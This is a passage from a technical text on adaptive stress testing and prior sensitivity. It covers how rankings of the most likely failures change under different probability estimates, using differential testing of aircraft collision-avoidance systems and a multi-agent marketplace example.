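A bonus for variety effectively changes the prior. AST adds up log probabilities, so adding a bonus b to a path's reward changes its rank as much as multiplying its probability by eᵇ. In the first column of the marketplace table, the log probabilities of A and B are about −9.90 and −11.74. Once the search has found A, a bonus of more than 1.83 for a new kind of failure puts B ahead of another version of A. Treating B as 6.25 times as likely would have the same effect as a bonus of 1.83. Testers who use such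 bonuses should also list each failure's original probability, so that readers don't mistake the order of discovery for an order of likelihood.

Even with a fixed prior and reward, the reported failures depend on the search algorithm. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found failures with higher likelihood than Monte Carlo tree search did. Testers who had used only tree search would have reported a "most likely failure" that was less likely than one deep reinforcement learning could find.

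### Comparing two versions

If nobody knows the true probabilities, it may be easier to ask whether a new version is worse than the old one. Differential testing runs two or more versions of a program on the same inputs and compares what they do. *DiffTestGen* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing versions of Python code, notes that this is especially useful when testers can't specify the correct output. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) recommends differential testing for systems whose models and training data keep changing, which is also true of AI agents.

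Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, combined this idea with AST. Their method runs two simulators side by side, one with the system under test and one with a baseline, and gives both the same random seeds. The reward has three parts:

- The search gains R_E if the system under test fails and loses R_E if the baseline fails.
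- If the system under test doesn't fail, the search loses that system's miss distance. If the baseline doesn't fail, it gains the baseline's miss distance.
- At each step, the search receives the log probabilities of the disturbances in both simulators.

The search looks for likely situations in which the tested system fails and the baseline does not. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting encounters and kept the ten best paths from each, or 27,000 in total. In 28 of these paths, there was a near-collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. When they swapped the two systems and repeated the search, they found 39 paths with a near-collision under TCAS but not under ACAS X.

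Paths from the same starting encounter can be close variations, so the number of encounters is better evidence than the number of paths. The 28 paths came from 10 encounters and the 39 from 22. If each of the 32 encounters had been equally likely to count against either system, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence in favor of ACAS X, and it agrees with the much larger ordinary simulations.

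The paths reveal more about why each system fails. ACAS X alerts pilots later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing fast. In one encounter, where an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, TCAS warned both pilots earlier than ACAS X did and kept the two aircraft apart. In another, TCAS reversed its instructions just as the pilots began to follow the earlier ones, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the near-collision. Engineers can learn from both cases without knowing how often they occur.

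Some errors in the prior cancel out when two versions of an agent are compared. Suppose a payment timeout leads to a double charge half the time with the old booking agent and a tenth of the time with the new one. The new agent then causes a fifth as many double charges after timeouts, whether timeouts affect 1% of payments or 5%.

The errors don't cancel if the versions fail for different reasons. Suppose the old marketplace is vulnerable only to the faulty update (A) and the new one only to the three errors (B). With q at 0.02, the new version fails about one-sixth as often as the old one if u is 10⁻⁴, but 16 times as often if u is 10⁻⁶. The two fail equally often at the same tie point as before, u = 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about the late alerts when they say the designer must weigh how likely the fast climbs are against the effect on more common encounters.

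A differential search also ignores, by design, weaknesses that both versions share. If a faulty update makes both the old and the new booking agent pay twice, the penalty for the old agent's failure cancels the reward for the new agent's failure. Testers still need an ordinary search to find these shared failures.

Differential AST can also rank failures differently from ordinary AST, because its reward adds the log probabilities of the runs in both systems, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities. When the two systems behave differently, they face different situations, and the same seeds can then produce different disturbances. Suppose a failure caused by a timeout has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and its baseline run has a probability of 10⁻⁸, while a failure caused by a denial and its baseline run each have a probability of 10⁻⁵. The products are 10⁻¹² for the timeout and 10⁻¹⁰ for the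 denial, so the denial ranks first although it is ten times less likely in the system under test. If the disturbances are the same in both simulators, each probability is squared and the order doesn't change.

This problem is likely to be worse for language models, because two versions of a booking agent will rarely write the same first message, so the hotel's agent will have different messages to answer. Testers can still keep the user's opening request and the timing of outages the same, and run each version many times. The fault-injection tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* saves matching records of runs with and without an added fault, but testers still have to compare them by hand.

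### Reweighting the runs

Testers can check how much their results depend on the prior without running any new simulations. Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012), in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, developed a way to do this for engineering models, such as flood simulations, where each run may take a lot of computing time. If N runs came from an old distribution f, the failure probability under a new distribution g is approximately

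(1/N) × Σ g(x)/f(x)

where the sum covers only the runs that failed. This is importance sampling with the roles reversed, since the runs already exist and the tester changes the distribution afterwards.

Suppose the testers simulate a million marketplace orders with u = 10⁻⁴, q = 0.02 and r = 10⁻³. On average, 50 orders fail because of a faulty update, eight because of three errors and one because of two unusual requests. To estimate the results for u = 10⁻⁶, the testers count each failure that involves a faulty update as 0.01 instead of 1. The 50 failures then count as 0.5, while the others keep almost the same weight, so B, the failure caused by three errors, now ranks first with eight.

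Lemaître and colleagues summarize the change with an index that is 1 if the failure probability doubles and −1 if it halves. Here the total falls from 59 to 9.5 per million, so the index is about −5.2. Readers can tell from this number that u matters, but not that a different failure is now the most probable. To rank failures, testers should calculate the index separately for each one, which gives −99 for A and practically zero for B and C.

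To choose the new distribution, Lemaître and colleagues shift the mean or variance of an input and otherwise change its distribution as little as possible. *An information geometry approach for robustness analysis in uncertainty quantification* (2020) objects that perturbing the mean or the variance is essentially an arbitrary decision, and uses a distance between distributions instead. The objection is fair, but testers who use a distance still have to decide how far to move the distribution.

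Another option, from Bayesian statistics, is to raise the prior to a power, which makes it more or less concentrated, and check how the conclusions change. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) do this in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, using importance sampling to avoid refitting the model. Testers could apply this method to one disturbance at a time. Raising the first column's probability of a faulty update, 10⁻⁴, to the power 1.5 gives 10⁻⁶, the value in the second column. B overtakes A at a power of only about 1.2.

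Changing one value at a time can miss a change in which failure ranks first. Starting from the first column, lowering q to 0.005 or raising r to 5 × 10⁻³ keeps A first, and lowering u to 10⁻⁶ puts B first. None of these changes puts C first, but lowering u and raising r together does. *Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* (2013) reweights failing runs in the same way for a model of underground carbon dioxide storage, and changes two inputs at once to study such interactions.

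### Failures that the first search never visited

Reweighting works poorly in the other direction. Suppose the testers run their million orders with u at 10⁻⁶ and later want results for 10⁻⁴. The runs will contain one faulty update on average, and there is a 61% chance that no order fails because of a faulty update. If none does, the estimate for A is zero whatever the weight. If exactly one does, it gets a weight of 100 and the estimate is 10⁻⁴, twice the true value.

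Mathematically, the old distribution must give a positive probability to everything that is possible under the new one. Lemaître and colleagues require this for their estimate. In their survey, Corso, Moss and colleagues similarly require that the sampling distribution used for importance sampling be able to produce every disturbance that leads to failure. If the first simulation contained no updates, the testers can't learn about updates from its runs, however many there are.

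Meeting the condition isn't enough if the weights become very uneven. Corso, Moss and colleagues suggest looking for large weights or, equivalently, a small effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative. A common formula for it is (Σw)²/Σw². If 100 failures have a weight of 1 and another has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is about 1.2, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the failure with the large weight.

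AST makes the problem worse because it concentrates on failures that are likely under the original prior. Suppose a search with u at 10⁻⁴ returns only 25 versions of the faulty update, much as the ordinary search at the crosswalk returned 25 of one failure. When the testers rescore the list with u at 10⁻⁶, a faulty update still comes first, at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The three errors are 16 times as likely as the faulty update under the new prior, but they aren't on the list.

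### Repeating the search

As with a set of priors, the remedy is to search again under widely different ones. If each of the three values in the marketplace can be low or high, there are eight combinations:

| | q = 0.005, r = 10⁻³ | q = 0.005, r = 5 × 10⁻³ | q = 0.02, r = 10⁻³ | q = 0.02, r = 5 × 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 10⁻⁶ | C | C | B | C |
| u = 10⁻⁴ | A | A | A | A |

A leads in half of the combinations, but that doesn't make it 50% likely to be the right answer, because the testers didn't assign probabilities to the combinations. The table is more useful for deciding what to find out next. A leads in every combination where u is 10⁻⁴, and it would lead for any permitted q and r as long as u is above 5 × 10⁻⁵. The testers should therefore try to estimate u more precisely before they study users.

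Testers could also repeat the search under the same prior, using different seeds, a longer search and a second algorithm. Lee and colleagues note that when AST returns a path without a near-collision, nobody can tell whether no failure was possible or the search missed it. If repeated searches under one prior rank different failures first, then a difference between the results under two priors may also be due to the search.

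Even repeated searches can leave whole regions of the disturbance space untested. The survey by Corso, Moss and colleagues describes coverage measures that don't require a probability model. One, dispersion, is the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no tested point. It suits quantities such as delays but is harder to apply to messages, which have no obvious distance between them.

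For agents, a simple grid may be enough to show what a search has missed. With ten agents and four kinds of disturbance, testers can check which of the 40 combinations the search has tried. If the payment agent's model never changed in any run, that square is empty, and testers have learned nothing about updates to that agent. A full grid is weaker evidence that the search was thorough, because one faulty update fills a square even if a hundred different faults are possible.

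### Reporting the tie points

Testers can give readers the tie points along with the leading failure, so that people with other estimates can work out their own ranking. For the first column of the marketplace table, where A leads, the report could include the following:

| Value | Estimate | Tie with A | Error needed to change the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ (B) | 6.3 times too high |
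| q | 0.02 | 0.037 (B) | 1.8 times too low |
| r | 10⁻³ | 7.1 × 10⁻³ (C) | 7.1 times too low |

The ranking is more sensitive to q than to the other two estimates, because B depends on q three times over. An error in q of less than a factor of two is enough to change which failure ranks first. But q is also the easiest of the three to check, because agents make errors often enough to count. Five hundred test requests to an agent would produce about 10 errors if q is 0.02 and about 18 if it is 0.037.

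Checking u is much harder. If faulty updates affected each order independently, testers would need nearly 190,000 orders without a faulty update to be 95% confident that u is below 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. But even a million orders from one month may cover only one or two updates.

Testers can use tie points to check assumptions as well as estimates. The formula q³ assumes that the three agents err independently. Suppose instead that a small share of each agent's errors comes from a cause that affects all three, such as a confusing message format. With q at 0.02 and u at 10⁻⁴, B becomes as likely as A when that share reaches about 0.2%. At the 10% share used in the earlier beta factor example, B would be about 40 times as likely as A. Testers who report that A is more likely should state this tie point first, because agents that share a model or tools could easily exceed it, and changing u, q and r alone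 would never reveal it.
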